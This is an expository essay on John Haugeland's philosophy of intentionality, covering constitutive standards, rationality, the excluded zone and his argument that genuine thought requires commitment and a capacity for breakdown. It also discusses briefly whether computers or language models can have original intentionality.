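# Must a thinker be able to fail? Haugeland on commitment, rationality and machine intentionality

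## Intentional states and four ways of failing

Intentionality is the property of being about something. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, a short entry for *The Oxford Companion to the Mind*, point out that a belief can be about icebergs and a film can be about Paris, but icebergs and Paris are not about anything. The word comes from a Latin verb for pointing or aiming at a thing. A fear or a photograph has intentionality as much as a plan does, so the term has no special connection to intending.

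John Haugeland (1945–2010), an American philosopher, wanted to know what something must be like to have this property in its own right. He studied physics as an undergraduate, then wrote his doctorate at Berkeley, where Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of artificial intelligence, mentored him. He taught at Pittsburgh and, from 1999, at Chicago. In *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985), he coined the phrase "good old-fashioned artificial intelligence" for the attempt to build a mind out of symbols and rules for manipulating them. He came to believe that only something capable of a demanding kind of failure can think about things as people do, and that computers cannot fail in this way.

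### Aboutness

Being about something seems to be a relation between two things, like sitting next to somebody, though an odd one. If Jones is the Mad Strangler, anyone who sits next to Jones sits next to the Mad Strangler. But a man can hope that Jones will marry his sister without hoping that the Mad Strangler will, because what he hopes depends on how he thinks of Jones.

The object does not have to exist either. People have believed in Poseidon, and someone can want a two-ton diamond although the world has never contained one. Dennett and Haugeland argue that the belief is not about the idea of Poseidon, since an atheist about Poseidon can agree that the idea exists. Likewise, the desire is not for the idea of the diamond, since the person already has that idea. A belief that a frog is green also cannot become a belief that a house is green and still be the same belief, whereas a chair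 stays the same chair whoever sits on it.

Franz Brentano, who revived the medieval term in the nineteenth century, held that all mental phenomena have intentionality and that nothing physical could have it, so the mental is not physical. Haugeland and his rivals, by contrast, hold that a physical thing can have beliefs, since people are physical things. They disagree about what a physical thing must be able to do to have them.

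### Original and derivative intentionality

A written sentence about Napoleon's exile on Elba is about him because people who have beliefs about him use its marks, in a shared language, to communicate about him. The marks get their aboutness from those people, just as a map gets its aboutness from its makers.

*Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, a 2006 interview (Haugeland and Pagondiotis), defines intentionality as *derivative* if something else that already has intentionality confers it, and as *original* if nothing else confers it. "Original" here means only "not derivative", so the definition leaves open which things have original intentionality. Haugeland remarks that most philosophers used to take for granted that only mental phenomena could have it. He introduced the two terms so that people could state this assumption and ask whether it is true.

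In a continuation of the entry he wrote with Haugeland, Daniel Dennett alone describes an American soft-drink machine whose coin detector enters an internal state, Q, whenever it accepts a coin. Q means "here is a US quarter", so the machine is in error when a metal slug triggers Q. Q has this meaning only because the machine's makers and owners want quarters. Someone then ships the detector to Panama and chooses it for a machine there because it accepts quarter-balboas just as readily. (American mints struck the quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from US quarter stock, so they match American quarters in weight, thickness, diameter and material.) Although nothing inside the device has changed, Q now means "here is a quarter-balboa", and an American quarter counts as a slug.

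Dennett thinks that human beliefs are no different in principle, and he rejects original intentionality for people too. His reasons come from interpretivism, the view that a system has beliefs if we can make good sense of what it does by assuming it is largely rational and attributing beliefs to it. Dennett lists Haugeland as an ally here, which is confusing because the two define "original intentionality" differently. Dennett uses the term to mean that there is always a fact about what a person's state means, whether or not any interpreter could find it. Haugeland requires only that the state's meaning does not come from something else that already has meaning.

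### Constitutive and regulative rules

Haugeland's account also needs a distinction between two sorts of rule, and chess has both. The International Chess Federation's Laws of Chess (FIDE, 2022) define castling as a single move in which the king goes two squares towards a rook and the rook goes to the square the king has just crossed. Neither piece may have moved before, nothing may stand between them, and the king may not start on, cross or land on a square that an enemy piece attacks. The same Laws forbid a player to distract or annoy the opponent in any way, which rules out chatting to them while they think.

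People could still play chess without the ban on distraction, but nobody could castle without the castling rule. A player could slide a king and a rook in the same pattern, but that would not be a chess move. The philosopher John Searle made the terms for this difference standard. In *Constitutive Rules*, he writes that a regulative rule governs behaviour that already exists, while a constitutive rule makes a new form of behaviour possible. His earlier example of a regulative rule was table manners, since people would eat with or without them. García-Carpintero, in *How to Understand Rule-Constituted Kinds*, finds the distinction in earlier work by John Rawls in 1955, the Polish legal scholar Czesław Znamierowski in the 1920s, and Adolf Reinach a decade before Znamierowski.

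Chess pieces depend on the rules as much as chess moves do. In some ornamental sets every pawn is a different figure, but Haugeland (1981) points out in *Semantic engines* that they are all pawns, because the rules give them all the moves of a pawn. Such rules set what he later calls a *constitutive standard*, which a thing has to meet to count as a thing of that kind.

There are two ways to describe what happens when somebody breaks a constitutive rule. Suppose a player castles while her king is in check. On one reading, she has not castled but only moved two pieces of wood, because nothing counts as castling unless the king is out of check. On the other, normative reading, she has castled when she should not have, because the rule forbids castling while in check. García-Carpintero defends the normative reading, largely by pointing to how people treat actual games. Gaylord Perry is in baseball's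 Hall of Fame although he is generally thought to have thrown illegal pitches throughout his career, and nobody infers that he and his team-mates were never playing baseball. Chess officials also treat a game as continuing after an illegal move. Under FIDE's rules, the arbiter restores the position from before the illegal move and gives the opponent two extra minutes, and a player normally loses only after making a second illegal move.

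### Rationality as a condition of belief

If rationality is constitutive of belief, it is like the rule for castling in chess, because being rational is part of what it is to have beliefs at all. On the alternative view, people first have beliefs and then, if they are sensible, keep them in good order, much as chess players keep quiet during a game. Imagine a woman who says that it is pouring with rain, spreads a towel on the lawn to sunbathe, agrees that the grass is bone dry, and sees no conflict in any of this. It is hard to credit her with the belief that it is raining.

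Haugeland made rationality a condition of this sort in 1981, when he asked what it takes for an interpretation of a computer's symbols to succeed. The interpretation has to make sense of the symbols. He thought this meant that the obvious consequences of what the system holds should be fairly easy to get out of it, and that the system should tend to remove incompatibilities by changing or dropping one of the conflicting items. He conceded that nobody had defined this notion of rationality very precisely. The condition allows for lapses, since an interpreter can understand an occasional false statement as false, but a stream of random falsehoods gives the interpreter no reason to think the symbols mean what he takes them to mean.

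The two readings of the castling rule also apply to rationality. If rationality is strictly constitutive, nobody can hold two flatly contradictory beliefs, because at least one of the two states would not be a belief. On the normative reading, a belief is a state that *ought* not to be held together with its contradictory, and people who hold both still have two beliefs but are wrong to.

### Four kinds of failure

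Suppose a doctor in the mid-nineteenth century, when many physicians blamed cholera on foul air, sees a man with cramps and vomiting. She concludes that he has cholera, but somebody has been putting arsenic in his tea.

Her belief presents the man as having a disease that he does not have. This is *misrepresentation*: a state presents its object as being some way that it is not. Quite simple things seem capable of it, and Dennett's coin detector misrepresents a slug as a quarter, if only by courtesy of its owners. (Why the slug should count as an error, and not as one more thing that the state stands for, is what philosophers call the disjunction problem.)

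This doctor counts an illness as cholera only if foul air caused it, so she tells the man's wife that foul air has made him ill. But she has visited his house, which stands on a windy hill and which he has not left for a month, and has written in her notes that no foul air can have reached him. She now believes both that foul air made him ill and that it did not. A *breach* occurs when a thinker violates a norm that applies to it, and she has violated the norm against contradictory beliefs. Her breach involves misrepresentation, since at least one of two contradictory beliefs must be false. Other breaches need not involve it. If she had diagnosed arsenic poisoning because of a dream, she would have been right about the man but unjustified in her belief. Much misrepresentation also involves no breach, because a careful doctor with misleading evidence can be wrong without being at fault.

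Suppose she notices the contradiction and tries to remove it. She examines the man again, doubts the diagnosis, and finds the arsenic. But the same conflict turns up with other patients who have not been poisoned. Families in clean air fall ill, men who work in the worst stench stay well, and better records only make the conflict worse. She keeps meeting combinations of findings that she can recognise but that her standards rule out, which Haugeland calls the excluded zone. Eventually she and her colleagues have to give up the foul-air theory, as medicine did later in the century. This is *breakdown*, in which the standards of a whole domain prove unworkable and people have to abandon them. A domain is the range of things that a set of constitutive standards makes it possible to recognise, in her case diseases as the foul-air theory sorted them. In the Haugeland and Pagondiotis interview,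 Haugeland distinguishes breakdown sharply from the ordinary work of reconciling theory and observation, which mostly succeeds. When that work keeps failing, the result is what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a crisis, and scientists may then have to give the whole thing up.

A run of wrong diagnoses could also ruin the doctor's practice, and her trust in the theory could kill her, since she shuts her windows against the smell and goes on drinking from the pump. Her *stake* is what she herself stands to lose by failing, and the fourth kind of failure is one in which the failing system has a stake. Unlike the other three, it adds no new way for things to go wrong. A printed card with the same diagnosis would misrepresent the man exactly as her belief does, but the card would lose nothing. Haugeland had already described in 1981 the intuition that a system with no stake in its own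 statements would only be producing noises, though he presented it then as a proposal for discussion.

So the claim that a thinker needs "a capacity for failure" could be any of four claims, and the theories differ over which to accept. Teleosemantics, the view that a state's content depends on what it, or the mechanism that uses it, was selected or trained to do, requires that states be able to misrepresent. Interpretivists can allow breaches only up to a point, because if a system is too irrational, there is nothing to interpret. Haugeland requires that breakdown be possible and that somebody care whether it happens.

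### The question about machines

When someone presses 9, minus, 6 and equals on a pocket calculator, it shows a 3. What makes the 3 a number, or the answer to anything? Haugeland constructs a code in which the string "7401×" reads "9 − 6 = 3". Under another translation, the same string begins "1 × 4 =", and there is no reason to expect it to come out true. The marks alone give no reason to prefer either reading. It is natural to conclude that the calculator's display has only derivative intentionality, meaning that it is about numbers because people built the calculator to do sums and read the display that way.

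In his continuation of the Dennett and Haugeland entry, Dennett imagines an encyclopaedia stored in a computer, with an elaborate system for answering typed questions. Naive users might think they were communicating with another person, he writes, though on the usual view the system is a tool and its meaning is a by-product of how people use it. A language model is a neural network trained to continue text, and usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. It can answer questions about Napoleon too, and its answers are about him at least in the way the ink was, since people wrote the text it learned from and people read what it produces.

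It is correct to say that a machine with only derived intentionality lacks original intentionality, but this doesn't explain what having it would take. Haugeland saw this problem in 1981, when he listed consciousness, original intentionality and caring as three things a machine might lack however well it performed, and asked what the second would require. He supposed then that it must depend on a suitable structure or suitable dispositions in relation to the environment, and he did not claim to know that a machine could never have them. By the time of the Haugeland and Pagondiotis interview, his answer was the ability to take responsibility for what one values and does, and he was "quite confident" that computational machines are incapable of it. Most theorists require less. *Machine Intentionality, the Moral Status of Machines, and the Composition Problem* (Anderson 2012) describes the most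 popular family of theories, according to which a machine has genuine intentional states if its internal states play the right functional roles and have the right causal connections to the world.

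## Haugeland's account of standards, objects and rationality

Haugeland worked out in two essays why beliefs have to be rational. "Pattern and Being" (1993) treats a person's beliefs as parts of a pattern that somebody else can recognise. "Truth and Rule-Following", written for his collection *Having Thought* (1998), is about recognition in general and how a whole community could agree on what it is looking at and still be wrong.

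### Patterns and their parts

"Pattern and Being" is a commentary on Dennett, who holds that beliefs are patterns in what people do, and that such a pattern is real if spotting it helps somebody predict what they will do. One example from this debate is the glider in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that the mathematician John Conway devised. Each cell is on or off, and its next state depends only on its present state and on how many of its eight neighbours are on. A glider is an arrangement of five "on" cells that reappears four steps later, one cell further along the diagonal. The cells themselves don't move, but anyone watching can see the glider and predict where it will be next.

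In *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, a chapter in a volume on Haugeland's work, Adams and Maher (2017) give two reasons why recognising a glider takes more than reacting to it. First, someone always recognises a definite thing, whereas a response can equally well count as a response to any of several things. Second, someone can misrecognise a thing. Dennett's coin detector only responds, since nothing in its state settles whether a quarter, a quarter-balboa or a slug would be the mistake.

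So recognition needs some criterion of correctness beyond the recogniser's own word. In an online discussion of the essay opened by Streetlight (2016), *Reading for Feburary*, another contributor, Pneumenon, imagines planning a chess game in advance and then announcing, each time a phone rings, that the phone has made the next move. Nobody has recognised a chess game in this example. The same "game" could have been played with a dripping tap, so nothing the phone did could have shown the announcement to be wrong.

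Haugeland holds that recognition has to answer to the thing recognized, but that "the criteria of correctness are induced from above", meaning that they come from the larger pattern. Suppose, for example, that someone scrawls THE CAT and makes the H and the A exactly alike, as two uprights leaning together with a bar across. Readers see an H in the first word and an A in the second. Nothing in the mark itself makes either reading correct, but a reader who took the middle letter of the first word for an A would be wrong, because of the word it is in.

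The word also depends on its letters, which looks circular. In Streetlight's discussion, a contributor called Pierre-Normand reads Haugeland as accepting this circularity. On this reading, the objects are patterns at one level, the standards that govern them are patterns at a higher level, and neither level is more basic. The glider works this way too. If somebody calls five cells a glider, and a moment later they have gone dark with nothing near them, he misread the arrangement, because a glider with a clear path keeps going. He needs to know what gliders do to discover his mistake.

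### Who insists on rationality

With beliefs and desires, the larger pattern is rationality. Suppose a woman opens an umbrella. She may believe that it is raining and want to stay dry, or she may believe that the sun is strong and want shade. Both pairs make sense of what she does, and an observer can choose between them only by seeing which better fits the rest of her behaviour. If she has just put on sunglasses, the second pair fits better. Whether it is correct to call one of her states a belief that it is raining depends on how that belief would fit with everything else she believes, wants and does.

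Haugeland found a similar thought in Donald Davidson. In a 1992 passage quoted in Jackman's *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, he writes that a state has to be rationally related to other mental states to "join the mental club". The corresponding condition for physical events is that they fit together under strict causal laws. A state that met neither condition would not count as a belief or a physical event at all, not even a defective one.

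In attributing beliefs, Haugeland writes, "we insist upon rationality". When someone seems irrational, we first look for an explanation that itself assumes rationality, and if that fails, we give up the attribution. When the woman sunbathes while saying that it is pouring with rain, her neighbour might first suppose that she was joking, or find out that she was on the telephone to her sister in Bergen and talking about the rain there. Either explanation leaves her with sensible beliefs. But if no explanation of this sort works and she still insists that rain is falling on the lawn she agrees is dry, he has to stop saying that she believes it is raining. If enough of what she does is like this, he may have to stop attributing beliefs to her altogether.

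The "we" who insist here are the people attributing the beliefs. The neighbour notices the conflict, looks for an explanation and gives up when he can't find one. The woman doesn't need to notice anything. The neighbour could insist on rationality in the same way when dealing with a thermostat or a chess program, though he might not find it. So the passage doesn't yet give any reason to think that a believer must hold *itself* to a standard. Haugeland came to require that as well, because he thought a thinker has to take responsibility for what it thinks.

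The passage also presents attributing beliefs as one example of adopting a stance towards things. For Haugeland, to adopt a stance, as the neighbour does towards the woman, is to take a stand, which means insisting that things meet certain standards and refusing to put up with it if they don't. He thinks that physicists do this with particles and chess players with rooks. In "Truth and Rule-Following", he tries to show that nobody could be right or wrong about an object without taking such a stand.

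### Why agreement is not enough

Suppose that a man looking across a valley at dusk sees a cow and says "deer", and that he reliably does this whenever he sees a cow at this distance. He seems to be making a mistake, but it is hard to say what makes it one. We could instead say that by "deer" he means "deer, or cow a long way off", in which case he has been right every time. This is the usual form of the disjunction problem. Jackman, who uses the example to explain Haugeland, points out that nothing in the man's sorting of animals shows which sortings are errors, because calling distant cows "deer" is as much a product of his ability as calling deer "deer".

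Perhaps his neighbours supply what is missing. If everybody else in the valley calls the animal a cow, he is out of line with them, and that may be all it is to be wrong. Jackman connects this answer with Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Haugeland accepts it for some things. If everybody in a village greets people with a nod, a nod is the greeting there, and the whole village can't be mistaken about it. If they all changed to a wave, the greeting would be a wave. Haugeland calls things like greetings and dance steps *instituted*.

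Deer are different, because everyone in the valley might mistake cows for deer at dusk. Haugeland says that an account of objectivity has a "fatal flaw" if it can't make sense of everybody being consistently wrong about something. Even if every doctor had blamed cholera on foul air, they would all have been wrong. On his view, objectivity requires that people can judge as their community thinks they should and still get the object wrong.

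A defender of the appeal to agreement could extend it to include later generations, or people who look more carefully. Then the people in the valley are wrong because visitors with binoculars would disagree with them. But the defender must explain why the visitors' judgement is better and not just different. If the explanation is that still more people side with the visitors, the same question comes up about them. If it is that binoculars show what the animal is really like, then something other than agreement makes the visitors' judgement better.

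Huemer (2020), in *Rule-governed Practices in the Natural World*, draws on Haugeland but keeps a role for agreement. He adopts Haugeland's idea that people who follow a rule must be resilient and not drop it at the first difficulty, but argues that only social creatures can follow rules, because following them involves constantly adjusting to how others behave. His main case is language, which changes as its speakers do and whose rules people mostly follow without having formulated them. This account suits grammar well, because if all English speakers start using a word in a new way, there is no further fact about how they ought to use it. It doesn't help with the animal across the valley, which stays a cow whatever people call it. The two views can both be right if people need a community to have standards, while the community's agreement does not settle whether things meet them.

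### The two skills and the excluded zone

Haugeland's own solution starts from a distinction between two kinds of skill, both of which a chess player has. *Mundane skills* are the abilities to recognise and deal with particular things in a domain. The player uses them to recognise the pieces and their positions, see that a piece has moved diagonally, and move one herself. She can also tell whether what she has recognised is in order, such as whether that piece was allowed to move diagonally. Haugeland calls this a *constitutive skill*. It is a monitoring skill, which she uses to check the results of her mundane skills for combinations that should not occur.

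Neither skill is useful without the other. The player can't tell whether a bishop has moved legally unless she can tell where it is, and without the standards of chess there would be no bishops to locate, only bits of wood.

Suppose that late in a chess game a player's only bishop, which started on a light square, is standing on a dark one. A bishop moves only diagonally, so it should never leave squares of its starting colour. The player can see the bishop on the dark square, so the position is *conceivable* for her, which in Haugeland's usage means that she has the resources to recognise it if it occurs. It isn't *possible*, because he counts only what accords with the standards as possible. (Here he sides with the strict reading of constitutive rules, not the normative one.) The excluded zone consists of everything that is conceivable but not possible.

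Haugeland requires that people could recognise cases in this zone if they occurred, and that none in fact occur. If players could not tell light squares from dark, they would never notice a bishop on the wrong colour, so the absence of such reports would mean nothing. And if bishops were always turning up on the wrong colour, there would be no game of chess.

In chess, people can keep the zone empty by their own efforts. If somebody knocks the board, the players put the bishop back. Nobody can do that with deer or planets. If people insist on a standard for such things, the things may or may not meet it, and people can only find out by looking. Haugeland therefore counts finding a set of standards that works as an achievement, and he thinks it involves a sort of discovery about the world. He calls it *disclosure*, and keeps "discovery" for what people find out within a domain they already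 have, such as that a particular rook can't be saved.

Many animals seem to have only mundane skills. Jackman's example is a frog that snaps at any small thing flying past. The frog distinguishes small flying things from large still ones, but it does not check one snap against another. Temple (2017), in *Answering Dreyfus's Challenge*, allows that a creature without language can have concepts if it can recombine its representations to solve problems. But he thinks this leaves out what is special about human rationality, and he uses Haugeland's theory of objectivity to explain it.

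### A deer that becomes a cow

The man in the valley checks his judgement three times, first by the animal's outline, then by the noise it makes, and finally by walking up to it. Each time he judges it to be a deer or a cow, so eight combinations of verdicts are possible. He also holds that an animal does not change from one kind to another. If he is dealing with the same animal throughout, this standard permits only two of the eight combinations, "deer" all three times or "cow" all three times.

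| Outline | Sound | Close range | Does the standard permit it? | Verdicts to change to get all deer | Verdicts to change to get all cow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| deer | deer | deer | yes | 0 | 3 |
| deer | deer | cow | no | 1 | 2 |
| deer | cow | deer | no | 1 | 2 |
| cow | deer | deer | no | 1 | 2 |
| deer | cow | cow | no | 2 | 1 |
| cow | deer | cow | no | 2 | 1 |
| cow | cow | deer | no | 2 | 1 |
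| cow | cow | cow | yes | 3 | 0 |

He gets "deer, cow, cow". This is in the excluded zone, so at least one verdict must be wrong, but he cannot tell which from the standard alone. He could reach a permitted combination by changing the first verdict to "cow", or by changing both of the others to "deer". The first option changes fewer verdicts, so he concludes that he misjudged the outline. Haugeland says that the other findings "gang up on" the odd one out.

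Without the standard, the man has no reason to correct himself when he says "deer" at six o'clock, "cow" at ten past and "cow" at quarter past. He can treat these as three verdicts about three moments, just as he would conclude that the grass had dried if he found it wet at six and dry at quarter past. Haugeland insists that no two findings are incompatible in themselves. Only someone who holds that animals don't change kind has any reason to think that "deer" and "cow" conflict.

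Counting verdicts is a crude way to find the mistaken one. With "deer, deer, cow", the count favours a deer, but a sensible farmer would rightly trust the close look, because a great many other findings support it. Animals that looked like cows from a yard away have gone on to give milk and have calves that looked like cows too, whereas he has often been wrong about outlines at dusk. Haugeland means a majority of this larger body of findings when he speaks of an overwhelming majority.

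The larger numbers also make the standard much more demanding. With ten verdicts instead of three, the standard permits only two of 1,024 conceivable combinations. If each verdict were a coin toss, three would agree a quarter of the time, and ten would agree about once in 500 tries. When people's verdicts about animals keep agreeing, they have some reason to think that there really are deer and cows, and that they can tell them apart.

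None of this would work if the man revised his skills too easily. If he responded to "deer, cow, cow" by deciding that some animals must change kind, no combination would ever show that he had made a mistake. Haugeland says that if people revise their skills at the first sign of trouble, all testing is "a farce". The same holds for the man's ability to tell deer from cows. If, having once said "deer", he heard every moo as the call of a deer, he would never get an excluded combination, but only because his first judgment would decide the later ones. Both skills have to be *resilient*, meaning that each can hold out against the other for a while.

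Suppose instead that the excluded combination survives every recheck. He makes sure that there was only one animal and that it never left his sight. He brings friends, who also get "deer, cow, cow", and then people in other valleys report animals that pass every test for deer at a distance and every test for cows close up. At some point they have to give up the standard that animals never change kind. His first verdict is then no longer a mistake, since the only thing against it was its conflict with the others. And if a deer was by definition something that stays a deer, there turn out to have been no deer in the valley. In such a breakdown, Haugeland says, the objects can bring down the whole arrangement, but in doing so they "annihilate themselves as what they are".

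People have no rule for deciding when they have reached that point. Pierre-Normand illustrates this in the Streetlight discussion with two planets. In the 1840s Uranus was not following the path predicted by Newton's laws. Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course. Astronomers looked where he told them to and found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed, Le Verrier proposed another unknown planet. Nobody found it, and Mercury's orbit made sense only after Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravity. Le Verrier's approach was reasonable both times, and he could not have worked out from Newton's laws that it would succeed only once.

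### Can a standard be false?

Jackman agrees that testing needs both skills but objects that Haugeland, as he reads him, treats them unequally. On this reading, Haugeland holds that the findings in a test conflict with one another and the standard brings out the conflict. He denies that the findings can conflict with the standard itself. But the man in the valley has three verdicts, along with the beliefs that he has been watching one animal and that animals don't change kind. These can't all be true, and it isn't clear why the belief that animals don't change kind couldn't be the false one.

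Jackman compares Haugeland's view to Henri Poincaré's view of geometry. For Poincaré, the axioms of geometry define what "point" and "straight line" mean. Nobody could then discover a straight line that broke the axioms, because it wouldn't be a straight line, though people might decide that another geometry was more convenient. If standards are like this, they are true by definition for anyone who holds them. Inquirers can find that a standard is unworkable and drop it, but they can never find out that it was false. Jackman calls this a quasi-conventionalist view, and thinks it lets the man be wrong about the animal but not about what animals are like.

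The first of Jackman's two main examples comes from Hilary Putnam, who imagined people discovering that the things they call cats had always been robots. If being an animal is part of the standard for cats, Haugeland seems to have to say that there never were any cats. Jackman thinks it far more natural to say that there were cats and everyone was wrong about them, though the philosopher Jerrold Katz did conclude that there were none. Jackman also notes a problem about timing. Haugeland says that constituted objects derive their status from an arrangement of skills "for as long as it lasts", which suggests that the cats existed until people discovered they were robots.

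The second is Thomas Kuhn's remark that scientists with competing paradigms work in different worlds. A paradigm is, roughly, the framework of theory and method that a group of scientists shares. Haugeland endorses the remark and explains it by placing the scientists' objects in different domains. But Aristotle's physics broke down, so on Haugeland's account its standards never disclosed a domain. Aristotelians would then have been talking about nothing, in what Jackman calls an elaborate fantasy, even though they lived in the same world as everyone else. It seems better to say that they and Galileo were both trying to find out how things move, and that the Aristotelians were wrong.

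Jackman has the same worry about treating rationality as strictly constitutive of belief, since nearly everybody seems to have some inconsistent beliefs.

Haugeland thought that standards were open to criticism. In passages that Jackman himself cites, he says that constitutive skills can be revised and repaired, and that in empirical inquiry, unlike in games, people may have to repair either sort of skill. They may need to modify several skills together until everything fits again. He compares this to the give and take of holism, the view that evidence bears on people's beliefs as a whole rather than one at a time. So it would be unfair to accuse him of protecting standards from evidence, especially as the people in the valleys gave theirs up because of what they saw.

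But a person can repair something without finding out that it was false, and Haugeland adds that to repair a constitutive skill is "to change the game itself". Jackman disputes this point. If the game has changed, the new standard doesn't correct the old one, because they are standards for different things. Jackman compares the position to a leaky ship whose core planks nobody can replace. The crew can rearrange everything else, but if that doesn't stop the water, they have to jump onto another ship.

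Haugeland could give a fairly good reply about the cats, although Jackman doesn't report him giving it. His domains are usually large, such as chess, physical objects or beliefs. People who learned that cats were robots would still hold that a cat stays in one piece, can be in only one place at a time and doesn't turn into a dog. They would have used unchanged standards for physical objects to discover something surprising about some of those objects. On that view, "cats are animals" was never a constitutive standard, and people can discover in the ordinary way that it is false.

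The reply doesn't work for physics, where the standards of the whole domain did change, and Haugeland's own account seems to create the problem. People gave up Newton's theory partly because of measurements of Mercury, which astronomers had made and interpreted with skills they had learned under that theory. If changing the standards meant that the old objects had never existed, those measurements would not have been of anything, and it is hard to see how they could count against Newton. For them to be evidence, astronomers before and after Einstein must have been looking at the same planet. So some mundane skills, and some of the objects people identify with them, have to survive the change of standards. We can then say that the old standards were false of those objects.

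Jackman's objection therefore succeeds against the claim that repairing a standard always changes the game. Haugeland could drop that claim and keep most of the rest. The man in the valley could then say that he had been wrong about animals, but he would still need a standard to find his mistake, would still have to hold on to it when it first gave trouble, and might still have to abandon it in the end.

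## Haugeland's argument from failure to commitment

From his account of how people find their mistakes, Haugeland drew a conclusion about what a thinker has to be like. He never set the argument out as a numbered list, but in his work from 1998 to 2006 he relies on these steps:

1. A state is about something only if it can be right or wrong in a way that depends on that thing.
2. It can be right or wrong in that way only if there are standards that exclude most of the findings somebody could conceivably make.
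3. Standards exclude something only if somebody upholds them.
4. Upholding them is empty unless violations can turn up and the whole effort can break down.
5. So original intentionality requires a thinker who is committed to standards and could fail.

A *committed* person, in Haugeland's sense, insists that things accord with a standard, works to resolve apparent violations, and is prepared to give up the standard if that work fails. The argument starts by requiring only states that can misrepresent and ends by requiring someone who can face breakdown, so Haugeland has to justify a much stronger requirement along the way.

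### Science as the test case

He made his fullest attempt in *Authentic intentionality* (2002), a chapter for a collection on computationalism, the view that the mind is some sort of computer. He starts from the premise that thinking presupposes intentionality, so if thinking is computing, computing must presuppose it too. He then argues that genuine intentionality presupposes a capacity for objective knowledge, meaning beliefs or assertions that are "true of objects nonaccidentally". He uses science as his example because people have studied it enough to know fairly well how it works.

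In his interview with Pagondiotis, Haugeland says that scientists differ from believers in folklore because they put their theories at risk. To do this, they need an experimental practice, with skilled people and good equipment, that can produce many different results, and a body of laws that only some of those results would fit.

Eighteenth-century chemists, for example, held that anything that burns gives off a substance called phlogiston, and that metals also give it off when heated. Suppose one of them heats some tin until it turns to powder, and finds that the powder weighs more than the tin did. She could have read a loss, a gain or no change off her balance. But on her theory the tin has only lost something, so the powder should not be heavier.

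Astrologers have a theory, but Haugeland thinks astrology has no credibility because they never risk being wrong. If an astrologer promises a client a difficult week and she comes back cheerful, he explains that the difficulty was inward, or that her moon sign softened it.

The chemist could also write down the weight and do nothing more. Her theory and her balance would be just as good, but she wouldn't be doing science, because she wouldn't care that they conflict. Haugeland calls caring about this "giving a damn", and it is the first of his two kinds of responsibility, the *ordinary* kind. A chemist who has it will check the balance, look for soot from the furnace, and find out whether the powder has taken up water from the air. *Computationalism* (2011), an online review of the 2002 collection, describes three levels of self-criticism in Haugeland's chapter. A scientist asks whether she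 did the experiment correctly, then whether it was the right experiment for testing her hypothesis, and only when all else fails whether the theory is right. Ordinary responsibility covers the first two levels and is usually all that scientists need.

But every check might confirm the extra weight, and other metals might behave the same way. Some chemists suggested that phlogiston makes things lighter, so that a metal gains weight by losing it. Eventually, chemists stopped believing in phlogiston. The second kind of responsibility, which Haugeland calls deeper or *authentic*, means facing the possibility of having to give up one's theory in this way. It is harder than the ordinary kind, partly because more is at risk. It is also harder because the chemist can use her theory to work out what a solution to a problem within it would look like, but once the theory itself is in doubt, she can't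 rely on it to decide whether to keep it.

In the 2002 chapter, Haugeland also distinguishes genuine intentionality from *ersatz* intentionality, which only looks genuine. Genuine intentionality is either *authentic* or *ordinary*, and he defines both in terms of responsibility.

### What Haugeland took from Heidegger

The word "authentic" comes from Martin Heidegger, the German philosopher who wrote *Being and Time* (1927). Haugeland preferred "ownedness". The review of *Dasein Disclosed* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes late papers in which ownedness and death are main themes.

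A village priest has learned from others what an altar is for, what a vow is and what makes a day well spent, and he seldom has reason to think about any of it. His fears are about particular things, such as a reprimand from his bishop, but what Heidegger calls anxiety has no particular object. The priest wakes up one morning and nothing threatens him, but the altar, the vestments and the hours of prayer have stopped mattering, and he no longer knows what he is supposed to be doing. Haugeland thinks Kuhn was describing this when he wrote about scientists in a crisis.

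Haugeland reads Heidegger on death in a similar way. In *Giving a Damn*, Pedersen summarises Joseph Rouse's chapter "Love and Death", in which Rouse quotes Haugeland's account of death as the "collapse of an understanding of being". People die in this sense when they can't go on understanding the world as they have, and the priest might live for another forty years afterwards. Many readers of Heidegger dispute this interpretation. They usually take Heidegger to be writing about individual people, whereas Haugeland applies the idea to whole ways of life, including sciences. But Haugeland's argument about intentionality could be sound even if he was wrong about Heidegger.

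Owning a way of life, on this view, means holding to it while knowing that it could collapse. A priest doesn't own his faith if he gives it up after one unanswered prayer, or if he would let nothing count against it. Haugeland asks the same of the chemist, who must neither drop her theory at the first odd result nor protect it forever.

In another chapter that Pedersen reports, Steven Crowell emphasises that commitment is first-personal. A philosopher's books and desk make sense to her as the things they are because she has committed herself to being a philosopher, and nobody else can make that commitment for her. Crowell thinks that when a way of understanding things collapses, the things are still there but have an "essential unintelligibility". So on his reading, Haugeland didn't believe that the contents of the chemist's flask ceased to exist when her theory failed.

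This makes Haugeland's remark about objects that "annihilate themselves" less alarming, but it only partly answers Jackman's objection. The chemists gave up phlogiston because a particular metal had got heavier. If only an unintelligible something remained after the collapse, nobody could say that the same thing had weighed less the day before, and the evidence against phlogiston would have been lost too.

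### Being wrong and finding out

Haugeland supports the first step by arguing that if intentional states could never fail, it would be empty to say that any of them succeeded. But a wish for a diamond isn't right or wrong, although it can go unfulfilled, and nobody could be wrong in believing that seven is prime. So the first step is best read as a claim about a thinker's states in general, not about each one. On that reading it is hard to deny, and the failure it concerns is misrepresentation.

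Haugeland uses an imagined species of insect-eating bird to examine what a creature needs in order to misrepresent something. The species evolved to avoid yellow butterflies because most of them were poisonous and most others were harmless. A healthy bird, in good light, rejects one of the rare yellow butterflies that are safe to eat. Haugeland says we have no grounds for claiming the bird mistook it for a poisonous one. The bird's response can mean only what normally triggers it, and a yellow butterfly triggered it.

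Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, argues that the bird did make a mistake. It behaved as if its surroundings were as they had usually been, and because they weren't, it missed a meal. If it had eaten a rare poisonous orange butterfly, it might have died. Toribio compares the bird to a person who, because of an optical illusion, sees ten steps outside her house when there are twelve, and falls. The person's eyes and brain are working as they should and nobody would blame her, but she has misrepresented the steps. Toribio calls this "mindless misrepresentation".

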